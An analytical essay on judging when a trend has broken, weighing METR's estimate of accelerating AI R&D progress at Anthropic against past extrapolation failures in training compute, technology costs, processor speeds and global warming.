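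METR found that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) gives the recent slope on METR's graph as about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. Both slopes are close to the ones Anthropic got in April with the break at Opus 4.5. The two fits are only partly independent, since both include the models from November to April.

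Other reasonable analysis choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the statistical interval. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, below the interval's lower end. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, and that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

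METR's graph includes unreleased models. Two of them have the same dates as public models, and their scores differ from those models' scores by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, which is three weeks of progress at the recent rate. dprkay thinks they are other versions of the same models. Another, labelled Model 4, scored so well that dprkay thinks it belongs to the Mythos line. Unreleased models can distort a slope in the same way as shorter release delays. If a fit covering a year of progress dates its first model by public release and its last by internal completion two months before release, steady growth looks 1.2 times as fast as it really is.

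Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check without the unreleased models. The seven Anthropic records from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 rise by 13.2 points a year. The five from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5 rise by 18.5 points a year, which is 1.4 times as fast. With a standard error of 4.5, the difference could easily be chance. Adding Fable 5.2, which came out four days after METR's assessment, raises the recent slope to 24.5 and the ratio to 1.9. This calculation omits any other Anthropic records since August, and the latest score comes from the revised index. With Fable 5.2 included, the public scores suggest roughly the same acceleration, but much of the evidence comes from that one model.

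The data could also reflect both a jump and a faster trend. dprkay accepts that METR's analysis is evidence against a jump alone, but finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. In that case, the jump would account for part of the apparent doubling, and extending the slope of 29 points a year would overestimate future scores.

The cause is also in dispute. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though non-AI factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. METR cited no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, that the break might be the 2024 reasoning speed-up reaching Anthropic late. OpenAI's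 rate of progress had roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's had not. If both companies went through the same one-time change, Anthropic's later break could have happened without AI accelerating research.

On this account, Anthropic's progress would have sped up in late 2025 while OpenAI stayed on its existing trend. OpenAI's latest models are some evidence against this, since GPT-6 Astra was above the September trend and GPT-6.2 Astra joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. These results could reflect a second speed-up across the industry, or an index revision that raised the strongest models' scores.

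METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing, and it added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

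Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation of the new rate puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors, possibly less than a year away. That forecast depends on the acceleration continuing, which one slope estimated over a single year can't establish.

### When a safety threshold depends on the slope

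Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks from its models, a doubling of the pace of progress counts as a "dramatic acceleration", according to Forecasting AI Futures. METR estimates that the pace has increased by a factor of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so it may or may not have doubled. A company that acts when its best estimate reaches 2, or only when the whole interval is above 2, would not act yet. A company that acts unless the whole interval is below 2 would already have acted. If sampling error were the only uncertainty, the chance that the pace has more than doubled would be roughly 40%.

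Requiring strong proof that the trend has changed delays the response. In the CUSUM example, the alarm came seven months after the pace doubled, and by then the models had made as much progress as they would have in 14 months at the old pace. Allowing more false alarms shortens the delay but leads to more unnecessary precautions. If missing a real doubling would do nine times as much harm as taking precautions needlessly, the company should act once the probability of a doubling passes 10%. The usual 5% significance test doesn't account for the harm from each kind of error.

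METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how such a threshold works in practice. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, and the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of the work. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

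Anyone setting the threshold also has to specify which causes of acceleration count. The slope of an index rises whether the cause is AI, a larger training run, or a new method that people invented. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra speed in METR's 1.9-fold estimate, AI alone has raised the pace about 1.7-fold, which is further from the threshold.

A company that writes its own threshold usually also chooses the benchmarks, the models and the break date. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much those choices matter. Fixing them before the next model arrives would prevent the company from picking a convenient break date afterwards. An outside evaluator could then apply the same rule to every model, including unreleased ones that the company already uses for its own research.

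## The dispute over growth in training compute

Nobody can yet check a forecast based on Anthropic's recent slope, but an earlier dispute over an AI trend has a known outcome. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 in the largest runs.

The post plotted 15 well-known results, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in late 2017. OpenAI estimated the training compute for each by either counting the operations in the network or multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually a third. It aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. That is 18.2 doublings in 61 months, or one every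 3.4 months, which agrees with the fitted line.

A doubling time of 3.4 months means 11.5-fold growth a year. By OpenAI's figures, AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5 × 10²³ operations in October 2017. If that trend had continued, the largest runs would have used 27,000 times that amount fifty months later, at the end of 2021. The largest known training run by then, for Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG, used about four times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

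By December 2026, the same rate gives 7.5 × 10³² operations. The largest known run listed by Epoch AI, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10²⁶, so the projection is 1.5 million times too high. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the capacity of the largest known data centre at 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and one-third utilisation, that data centre would take nearly 50,000 years to complete the projected run. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) recorded that OpenAI's post originally gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. The correction to 3.4 months almost doubles the December 2026 projection.

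OpenAI did not forecast any of these numbers. It wrote that past trends can't show how long growth will last, and that cost would eventually limit it. It also thought the trend could continue for several more years, and warned against being confident of a slowdown in the short term.

In November 2019 OpenAI added results going back to 1959, which showed training compute doubling roughly every two years until 2012. It kept the 3.4-month doubling time for the period after 2012 and said it was very uncertain about the future. By then, AlphaGo Zero's training run had been the largest known for two years, although the trend implied a run about 160 times as large.

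### Lyzhov's objection

In April 2021 Alex Lyzhov argued that the trend had ended around the time OpenAI published it. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Lyzhov added seven later models to OpenAI's data. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov counted about ten doublings of compute between 2015 and 2018 and less than one in the next three years. Staying on the trend would have required a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

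Lyzhov was right that the 3.4-month trend had failed, but the pace since AlphaGo Zero, a doubling time of more than four years, would have been a poor replacement. Extended from GPT-3, it gives about 5 × 10²³ operations for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵, about 40 times as many. AlphaGo Zero distorted both estimates, in opposite directions, because it came near the end of OpenAI's series and at the start of Lyzhov's comparison.

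### Three eras

Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. To qualify, a system generally had to be highly cited, historically important, a major advance on earlier results or in notable practical use. They chose both break dates by judgement, without a statistical search.

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" puts the first break in 2010, when researchers were already training large models on graphics chips and deep networks had begun to achieve competitive results. Many people date the deep-learning era from AlexNet in 2012 instead. The choice barely changes the doubling time of training compute after the break, which is 5.6 months with a 2010 start and 5.7 months with a 2012 start.

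Sevilla and colleagues thought that the second break, in late 2015, was the appearance of a separate group of "large-scale" models rather than a change in slope. The group began with AlphaGo and sat 100 to 1,000 times above the existing trend, while other models continued as before. To define it, they compared the logarithm of each model's compute with the average for models published at around the same time, and divided the difference by the standard deviation. From 2016 on, models more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average counted as large-scale. Models more than two standard deviations below it counted as outliers, and they dropped five of these, often from new research areas such as poker. In both cases they first picked the models by eye and then set a threshold to match.

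| Models | Period | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1952–2009 | 21.3 |
| All | 2010–2022 | 5.6 |
| Regular-scale | 2016–2022 | 5.9 |
| Large-scale | 2016–2022 | 10.7 |
| Record-setters | 2016–2022 | 8.5 |
| Record-setters without AlphaGo Master and Zero | 2016–2022 | 7.5 |
| All, OpenAI's window | 2012–2017 | 3.7 |
| Regular-scale, OpenAI's window | 2012–2017 | 4.5 |

AlphaGo Master was an earlier 2017 version of the Go program. Removing it and AlphaGo Zero increases the number of record-setters from seven to nine, because models that had fallen short of those two then count as records. With both included, the doubling time is about a year according to the paper's text, but 8.5 months according to its table.

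The evidence for a separate group of large-scale models is weak. Lowering the Z-score threshold from 0.76 to 0.54 changed the group's doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months, but every such test assumes that two groups exist. A single normal distribution would put 22% of models above 0.76, close to the 24% (20 of 83) that Sevilla and colleagues found. They said they were not confident in the distinction.

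Sevilla and colleagues refit OpenAI's window with 31 models, twice OpenAI's sample, and still found a doubling time of 3.7 months, so growth within that window really was fast. From December 2017 to early 2022 the doubling time was 4.5 months, yet a single line through both periods gives 5.7 months, longer than in either period. The combined line is flatter because the second period's line starts about 20 times lower than the first one ends. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the steep early slope to the arrival of large-scale models near the end of OpenAI's window, but that can't be the whole explanation, since regular-scale models alone show the same pattern, with doubling times of 4.5 months before December 2017, 4.2 after and 5.7 overall.

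### Epoch AI's later estimates

By 2024 Epoch AI had three times as much data and a simpler definition of the frontier, which included any model among the ten largest training runs at its release. Its *Training compute of frontier AI models* found that compute grew by a factor of 5.3 a year from 2010 to May 2024. BIC strongly favoured a slowdown at the start of 2018, to 4.2 times a year when AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were excluded. Including them lowered the later rate to 3.3, so they affect the size of the slowdown but not whether there was one. Epoch AI recommended summarising recent growth as four to five times a year.

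The current estimate is similar. On its dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months.

GPT-4 offers a test of the rates that forecasters had proposed before it came out. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations in May 2020, and extending each rate from there gives these projections for March 2023:

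| Rate | Doubling time (months) | Projected operations | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2012–2017 | 3.4 | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 14 times too high |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all models since 2012 | 5.7 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | about right |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale since late 2015 | 9.9 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 6 times too low |
| AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3 | 53 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 43 times too low |

The long window that included every model did best. The large-scale trend, meant to describe models like GPT-4, did worse, probably because it began with the AlphaGo programs. Epoch AI also calculated that, before GPT-3, its own methods would have shown growth of 3.2 times a year for all notable models and 6.9 times a year for the frontier. Extrapolating those rates to March 2023 gives between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4 falls inside that range, but the range is wide.

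### Why the fast trend ended

The period OpenAI measured began just as researchers started to use computing power that already existed. According to its post, researchers usually trained on one to eight graphics chips until 2014, then on 10 to 100, until new methods from 2016 onwards made much larger runs practical. Epoch AI suggests that experiments before 2018 were small relative to the available hardware, so they could grow quickly until they reached about 10²² operations, after which developers needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, but language models later followed a similar pattern. Training compute for the ten largest grew very fast until about mid-2020, when it caught up with that of the largest models of other kinds, and then slowed to fivefold growth a year.

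AlphaGo Zero was also an unusual model to end a series with. Most of its training compute went into simulating games of Go to generate data. By one rough estimate, it cost $35 million, against $4.6 million for GPT-3, which came out two and a half years later. DeepMind spent far more on this project than was usual at the time, and one such project doesn't imply that the next will have a larger budget.

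The third problem was cost, which doesn't appear in a series of compute figures. Two months after OpenAI's post, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) called the growth astoundingly fast and examined how long it could last. *On AI and Compute* reports Carey's observation that compute per dollar was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the trend, so companies had to be spending much more on each training run. To sustain the trend, spending would have had to keep growing by a factor of 6 to 10 a year.

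Starting from $35 million in October 2017, the cost of a single run would have reached $1 trillion between spring 2022 and spring 2023, matching OpenAI's figure for the world's total annual hardware budget. Starting from $5 million delays the date by only about a year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models actually grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016.

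### What a test could have shown in 2018

OpenAI's post includes worked figures for 11 of its 15 models, and AlphaGo Zero's figure follows from the 300,000-fold ratio. A least-squares line through these 12 figures gives a doubling time of 3.3 months, close to the published 3.4, so they can stand in for the full set.

An outlier test would not have flagged AlphaGo Zero. Its training compute is 11 times the trend line's value, but the other models scatter so widely that its studentised residual is only 1.1. DQN, an Atari-playing program from 2013 that used about 1/200 of the compute of AlexNet, stands out more, with an externally studentised residual of 3.6 in absolute value. Leaving out either model lengthens the doubling time to about 3.6 months, and leaving out both lengthens it to 4.1. The Theil–Sen estimate is 3.3 months. Even a 4.1-month doubling time, extended from AlphaGo Zero, implies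 more than 4,000-fold growth by the end of 2021.

The choice of starting point mattered more than any of these adjustments. Drawing the trend with a 3.4-month doubling time through the middle of the 12 points, instead of from AlphaGo Zero, lowers the projection for the end of 2021 from 27,000 times AlphaGo Zero's compute to 1,900 times. That is still far too high because the slope is too steep. With a 5.7-month doubling time, the same method gives 2.4 times, close to the actual figure of 4 times, but a forecaster in 2018 had no good reason to choose that slope, which comes from data up to 2022.

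A break test would not have helped either. Training compute doubled every 5.6 months across the eight models up to the end of 2015, and the four later models are well above that trend. A Chow test for a change at the start of 2016 gives an F of 2.0, below the 4.5 needed for significance even if the date had been fixed in advance. A significant result would have pointed to faster growth, but growth then slowed. Epoch AI's test could find the slowdown because it had six years of later models, and it required at least ten data points on each side of the break.

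The uncertainty of the fit was a better warning. For the 12 models, the 95% interval for the doubling time is 2.3 to 5.4 months. For a new model in May 2020, the 95% prediction interval extends a factor of 2,700 above and below the fitted line. GPT-3 was about a factor of 30 below the line, well within that interval. The scatter was so large that the 2018 fit was compatible with almost any later growth, including the slowdown.

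## Trend breaks in other technologies and in climate records

The dispute over training compute concerned a single trend, so it can't show how often extrapolation fails. Cost records for dozens of other technologies allow a broader test, because researchers can make thousands of forecasts from the early years and check them against the later years.

### Forecasting the cost of 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas for how a technology's cost falls, using 62 cost series, each 10 to 39 years long, for products ranging from transistors to beer. They include two well-known formulas: Moore's law, which in its general form has cost falling by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, which has cost falling by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

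For each series, they fitted the formulas to the data up to a given year, forecast the later costs, then moved on a year and repeated the test. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind because production of most technologies grew roughly exponentially, so each doubling took about the same time and the two laws made almost the same forecast. A 2017 follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found that the two laws' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size.

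A formula from the economist William Nordhaus, which combines the two laws, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. For the remaining formulas, errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

### Cost as a random walk with drift

Nagy and colleagues extended each fitted line, even when the latest cost was far from it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started from the latest cost instead, and their short-term forecasts were more accurate on average. Their model is

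yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average change per year (the drift) and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each shock is permanent. To estimate the drift from the last m yearly changes, the forecaster subtracts the first value from the last and divides by the time between them:

estimated μ = (yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ) / m

This method's estimate depends entirely on the first and last data points, because the values in between cancel out. Using METR's scores for the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, it gives a doubling time of 151 days, compared with 131 days from least squares. Varying Opus 4.5's score alone across its 95% interval gives doubling times from 128 to 176 days.

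For a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the bracket comes from future shocks, and τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift. The two are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back, and beyond that the drift error dominates. The fraction in front allows for having to estimate K. Taking the square root gives the typical error as a multiple of one year's shock:

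| Years ahead | 5 yearly changes | 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

Lengthening the fitting window also improves precision less under a random walk than under a straight line with independent errors. The variance of the estimated drift is K²/m, so halving the window doubles the variance, compared with an eightfold increase for the straight line. Extra data points within the same period don't make the drift estimate more precise. With twenty models released over three years, the estimate of the long-run pace would depend only on the first and last.

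### What the backtests found

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies whose costs had fallen significantly. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on six years of data. The errors grew with the forecasting horizon at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted, because shocks in neighbouring years tended to have the same sign. After they adjusted for this, the model matched the errors well. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress was somewhat slower than forecast.

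Forecast errors kept shrinking as the window grew to 16 yearly changes, the longest in the main test. They shrank by about as much as they would if the drift never changed. If large breaks were common, the older data should have made the forecasts worse. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that several of their series contain clear breaks, but conclude that breaks are not large or frequent enough to prevent useful forecasts.

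This is the best evidence for using a long window, but it may not apply to AI. About three-quarters of the 53 technologies are chemicals and metals, most of which became cheaper by 10% a year or less. Farmer and Lafond also chose the technologies by their improvement over the whole record, which excludes any whose progress stopped early or reversed, such as nuclear electricity, whose cost rose.

Faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks. Extending Farmer and Lafond's two fits of this relationship to METR's 131-day doubling time implies that a typical yearly shock would multiply or divide the time horizon by between 2 and 4. This extrapolation goes far beyond the range of their data. In the one available check, the error was much smaller, with METR's November 2026 figure at three-quarters of the projection from the 2023 window.

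### What a break means in a random walk

If errors around a trend line are independent, the chance that ten values in a row all fall on the same side of it is 1 in 512. In a random walk, the chance that the first ten steps all fall on the same side of the true trend is 35%. Long runs on one side are therefore common in random walks, which is why the usual sup-F search finds breaks in nearly all of them.

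A random walk also doesn't need level shifts as a separate category, since every shock is a small level shift. A break in the usual sense is a change in μ. To test for one at a known date, the forecaster compares the average yearly change before and after it. With m₁ changes before the date and m₂ after, the standard error of the difference is

K × √(1/m₁ + 1/m₂)

Solar modules had a drift of about −10% a year and a K of 0.15. The standard error of the difference between two successive decades' average rates is 7 percentage points a year, or 9 after allowing for correlated shocks. If prices fell 10% a year for one decade and then stayed flat for the next, the difference would be only about one standard error. A forecaster who accepts the random-walk model would need several decades of solar prices to confirm that progress had stopped.

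### DNA sequencing

The cost of sequencing a human genome is an example of a break that no test could miss. Farmer and Lafond used figures from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, which before adjustment for inflation look like this:

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 – October 2007 | $95 million | $7.1 million | 35% |
| October 2007 – October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,700 | 82% |
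| October 2011 – October 2013 | $7,700 | $5,100 | 19% |

The cost of DNA sequencing fell 21-fold between October 2007 and October 2008. The six earlier yearly changes in log cost had a standard deviation of 0.18, so the random-walk forecast for October 2008 missed by 13 standard errors. The drop had a publicly known cause. In early 2008, the large sequencing centres had switched to new machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments in parallel.

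A forecaster in October 2008 could therefore be sure that something had changed, but couldn't tell what would follow. If the drop was a one-time level shift and costs then fell at the old pace, they would reach $94,000 three years later. If they kept falling 21-fold a year, they would reach $38. The actual cost was $7,700, so the first forecast was 12 times too high and the second about 200 times too low.

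By October 2011, four years of data made the new pace look established. Extrapolating it gave a cost of about $250 for October 2013, one-twentieth of the actual cost. Extending the pre-2008 pace from the October 2011 cost gave $3,300, which was much closer.

The random-walk model can include the break only by treating it as noise. Over the whole record, Farmer and Lafond estimate an average fall of 57% a year, which matches none of the three periods. They estimate K at 0.83, more than four times its value before the break.

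### Solar power

Solar module prices fell by about 10% a year from 1980 to 2013, but not smoothly. Nagy and colleagues forecast the cost of solar electricity from data ending in 2009, when it had been rising for several years. They kept the long-run trend, so they projected a sharp fall in the first year as costs returned to it. A forecaster looking only at the years of rising costs could have concluded that the trend had ended.

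More expensive materials had caused the rise, which industry experts expected to be temporary. Module prices then fell steeply, to $0.82 per watt by 2013. Here the trend line did better than the random walk, which would have treated the rise as permanent. Farmer and Lafond forecast further falls of about 10% a year from 2013, with a 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

For years, the International Energy Agency projected that yearly solar installations would level off, but they kept growing. In its 2014 high-renewables scenario, solar panels generated 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, up from 11% in an earlier version. By 2024 solar already supplied about 7%, and its share had roughly doubled in three years.

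Simply extending the growth trend led to the opposite error, an overestimate. Farmer and Lafond calculated that solar energy, then growing 42.5% a year, would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if past trends continued. On that path, its share would have been about 6% in 2024, roughly twice the actual figure. They warned that their extrapolation lacked good error estimates and that production seems more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth.

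Expert forecasts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond cite estimates of nuclear power costs in the US that were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

### Processor speed

Processor clock speed, the number of basic cycles a processor runs per second, rose quickly for years and then nearly stopped rising. Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 66 megahertz in March 1993 and 3.06 gigahertz in November 2002, a doubling every 21 months. At that rate, speeds would have reached 6.8 gigahertz in November 2004 and about 160 gigahertz in November 2012. Intel's fastest chip in November 2004 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, and desktop chips still ran at around 4 gigahertz eight years later.

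In 2004 nobody could have told from the clock-speed series alone whether this was a delay or a lasting change, because the shortfall was less than one doubling. Engineers had better evidence, because they knew that smaller transistors no longer allowed the voltage to fall as it had before, so faster chips became too hot to cool cheaply. That year Intel cancelled its planned successor to the Pentium 4 and turned to chips with several processing cores.

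The number of transistors on a chip kept growing, so whether progress had slowed depended on the measure. Software that could divide its work between cores kept getting faster, but other software gained much less. AI forecasters have a similar problem when the ECI and the time horizon accelerate but WeirdML scores do not.

### Jumps measured in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps to learn how likely one might be in AI. For each new data point, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020, calculated

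size of jump = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly rate − years elapsed

If a measure had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, that would be 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. For exponential trends, AI Impacts did the same calculation with logarithms. It called jumps of more than ten years "substantial" and jumps of at least 100 years "large". It also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough to call the jump "robust".

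| | All jumps over 10 years | Large | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one (of 38) | 20 | 15 | 12 |

Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons, caused the 14 large, robust jumps, since some events affected more than one measure. About 1.4% of new data points were such jumps, but they accounted for 14% of all progress. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they describe these rates as something like an upper bound for technology in general. Neither of the two AI cases, the best chess programs' ratings and AlexNet's results in image recognition, contained a jump of ten years or more.

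Jumps often coincided with a change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a relatively sharp change of this kind, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. If each of the 14 is among the 20 trends that had any jump, 70% of the trends with jumps also changed pace at one of them. The share of individual jumps followed by faster progress must be lower, because many trends had several jumps. For example, structure height jumped with the Egyptian pyramids, but nobody built a taller structure for nearly 4,000 years afterward.

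The size of a jump, measured in years of progress, depends heavily on the earlier trend. In 1987 a new superconducting material raised the highest temperature at which superconductors worked by about 57 kelvin, equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate of 0.41 kelvin a year. At the new rate of 5.7 kelvin a year, the same gain would equal only ten years. The size also depends on the choice of curve. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

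These counts can't give a base rate for the jumps that AI forecasters argue about, because jumps of a few months would not appear in the AI Impacts data. Claude Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the ECI trend, while ten years of progress at METR's 131-day doubling time would be 28 doublings of the time horizon. The link between jumps and changes of pace is more useful, because it is a reason to treat a level shift as weak evidence of faster growth to come.

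### The warming pause

Researchers have tested global temperature for trend changes more thoroughly than perhaps any other series. The year 1998 was exceptionally hot because of a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Trends calculated from that year showed slower warming than the trend since 1970, and people began to speak of a pause in global warming. Risbey (2018) counted more than 200 articles in the climate literature that discussed it. Most compared a short recent trend with an earlier one, and a hot starting year can make such a comparison show a slowdown even when the underlying trend hasn't changed.

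Cahill, Rahmstorf and Parnell (2015), in *Change points of global temperature*, fitted connected straight lines to four temperature records and let the data determine when the slope changed. They found three changes, around 1912, 1940 and 1970. The fit did not converge on a fourth, and forcing an extra change in 1998 or 2001 made little difference to the fitted line.

Failing to find a pause is evidence against one only if the method would have found a real pause. Cahill and colleagues therefore made 100 artificial records in which warming stopped completely in 1998. Their method found the change in 92 of them, so a complete pause was unlikely. A partial slowdown would have been harder to detect.

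Record heat in 2014, 2015 and 2016 led to talk that global warming had accelerated. In *Global temperature evolution*, Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017) found no statistical evidence that these records marked faster warming, or that warming had slowed before them. Rahmstorf said "it's all in the noise" in the Potsdam Institute's announcement.

### The warming surge

After the record heat of 2023, *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) again found no change of slope after the 1970s. The 2023 temperature was above the 99th percentile of the paper's forecast, but one extreme year was not enough to establish a new trend. When the method wrongly treated the errors as independent, it reported extra changes around 2000 and 2012.

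They also calculated how large a change would have to be before their test could find it. In one of the records, the best candidate for a break was in 2012, with warming 53% faster afterwards. With only 11 years of later data, the increase would have had to exceed 100% to be significant. The table gives the smallest detectable increase for two other dates:

| Warming rate changes in | Data to 2024 | Data to 2030 | Data to 2040 |
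|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 67% | 61% | 55% |
| 2010 | 84% | 58% | 39% |

Skeptical Science's *The great acceleration debate* objected that the expected acceleration was well below what the test could detect. Beaulieu and colleagues had already written that a change might exist but be too small or too recent to find. They also noted that removing known sources of variation would allow earlier detection.

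In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (2026), Foster and Rahmstorf estimated how much El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun had affected each month's global temperature, then subtracted those effects. Neither of their tests found a significant acceleration in the original data. In the adjusted data, a search for a single change of slope found one in 2013 or 2014, with over 99% confidence in all five temperature records. Without the hot years 2023 and 2024, the result was still significant at the 95% level in two of the five.

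Foster and Rahmstorf estimate current warming at 0.34 to 0.42 °C per decade using a line with one bend, and at 0.25 to 0.29 using a quadratic curve. Both fit significantly better than a straight line. If the current rate held, the next half degree of warming in NASA's record would take 14 years by the bent line's estimate and 19 by the quadratic's. Foster and Rahmstorf prefer the bent line for estimating the present rate because rates from moving ten-year windows agree better with it.

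Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, finds the methods generally sound but notes that the tests do not account for uncertainty in the adjustment. If some of El Niño's effect remains in the data, the true confidence is lower. Robert Lund, who co-wrote the 2024 study, was still unsure whether warming had accelerated, according to Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*. Lenssen adds that a trustworthy forecast must explain what is driving the change, which the new study does not do. Foster replied that the projected date for passing 1.5 °C would hold only if the recent pace continued.

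### Where the parallel with AI fails

An AI trend emerges from its noise much faster than warming does. Yearly temperatures scatter by roughly 0.1 °C around a trend of about 0.02 °C a year, so the trend takes five years to rise by as much as the typical scatter. Reasoning models' ECI scores scatter by 1.2 points around a trend of 14.2 points a year, so their trend rises by as much as the scatter in one month. Confirming that the pace of AI progress has doubled is therefore unlikely to take a decade, even allowing for errors shared across ECI scores.

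Global temperature can't jump to a new level and stay there, because the oceans take years to warm. Cahill and colleagues relied on this when they required their line segments to meet. AI scores can jump whenever a developer releases a much larger model, so a fit that requires the segments to meet may represent a jump as a change in slope.

Temperature series also include every year, not just those that set a new high. Keeping only the record years, as a frontier series does, would leave 1998, 2005, 2010 and 2014 in most datasets, and the seven-year gap after 1998 would look like a pause even though warming continued. The year of slow progress after GPT-4 is a similar gap between records, but forecasters can check it against the models that didn't set records.

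Foster and Rahmstorf could subtract El Niño because scientists measure it separately and it has no lasting effect on the warming trend. AI has no obvious equivalent. Adjusting scores for training compute would remove a major cause of the trend, and the adjusted scores would instead measure how much models improve at a fixed level of compute.

Climate scientists can also compare the record with physics. Warming depends roughly on the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, so exponential growth in that concentration should warm the planet at a nearly constant rate. Cuts in air pollution that had been cooling the planet should speed up the warming. Climate models on average show the rate rising from 0.18 °C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30 °C in 2013–2025, although individual simulations vary widely. AI forecasters have no comparably tested model of how steep a capability trend should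 be, and they disagree about how much a given boost to researchers' productivity would speed up progress.

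## Combining the choices into one forecast

AI forecasters have no tested theory of how steep a capability trend should be, so they often can't tell which window, break date or curve is right. If they pick one set of choices, the forecast's interval covers only the noise that remains after those choices, not the uncertainty about the choices themselves. Combining forecasts from several sets includes that uncertainty, but the forecaster must then decide how much weight to give each set.

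### Weights for the candidates

When several models describe the same data, their BIC scores can supply the weights. If Δ is the gap between a model's BIC and the lowest BIC in the set, then

weight of model i = exp(−Δᵢ/2) / Σ exp(−Δⱼ/2)

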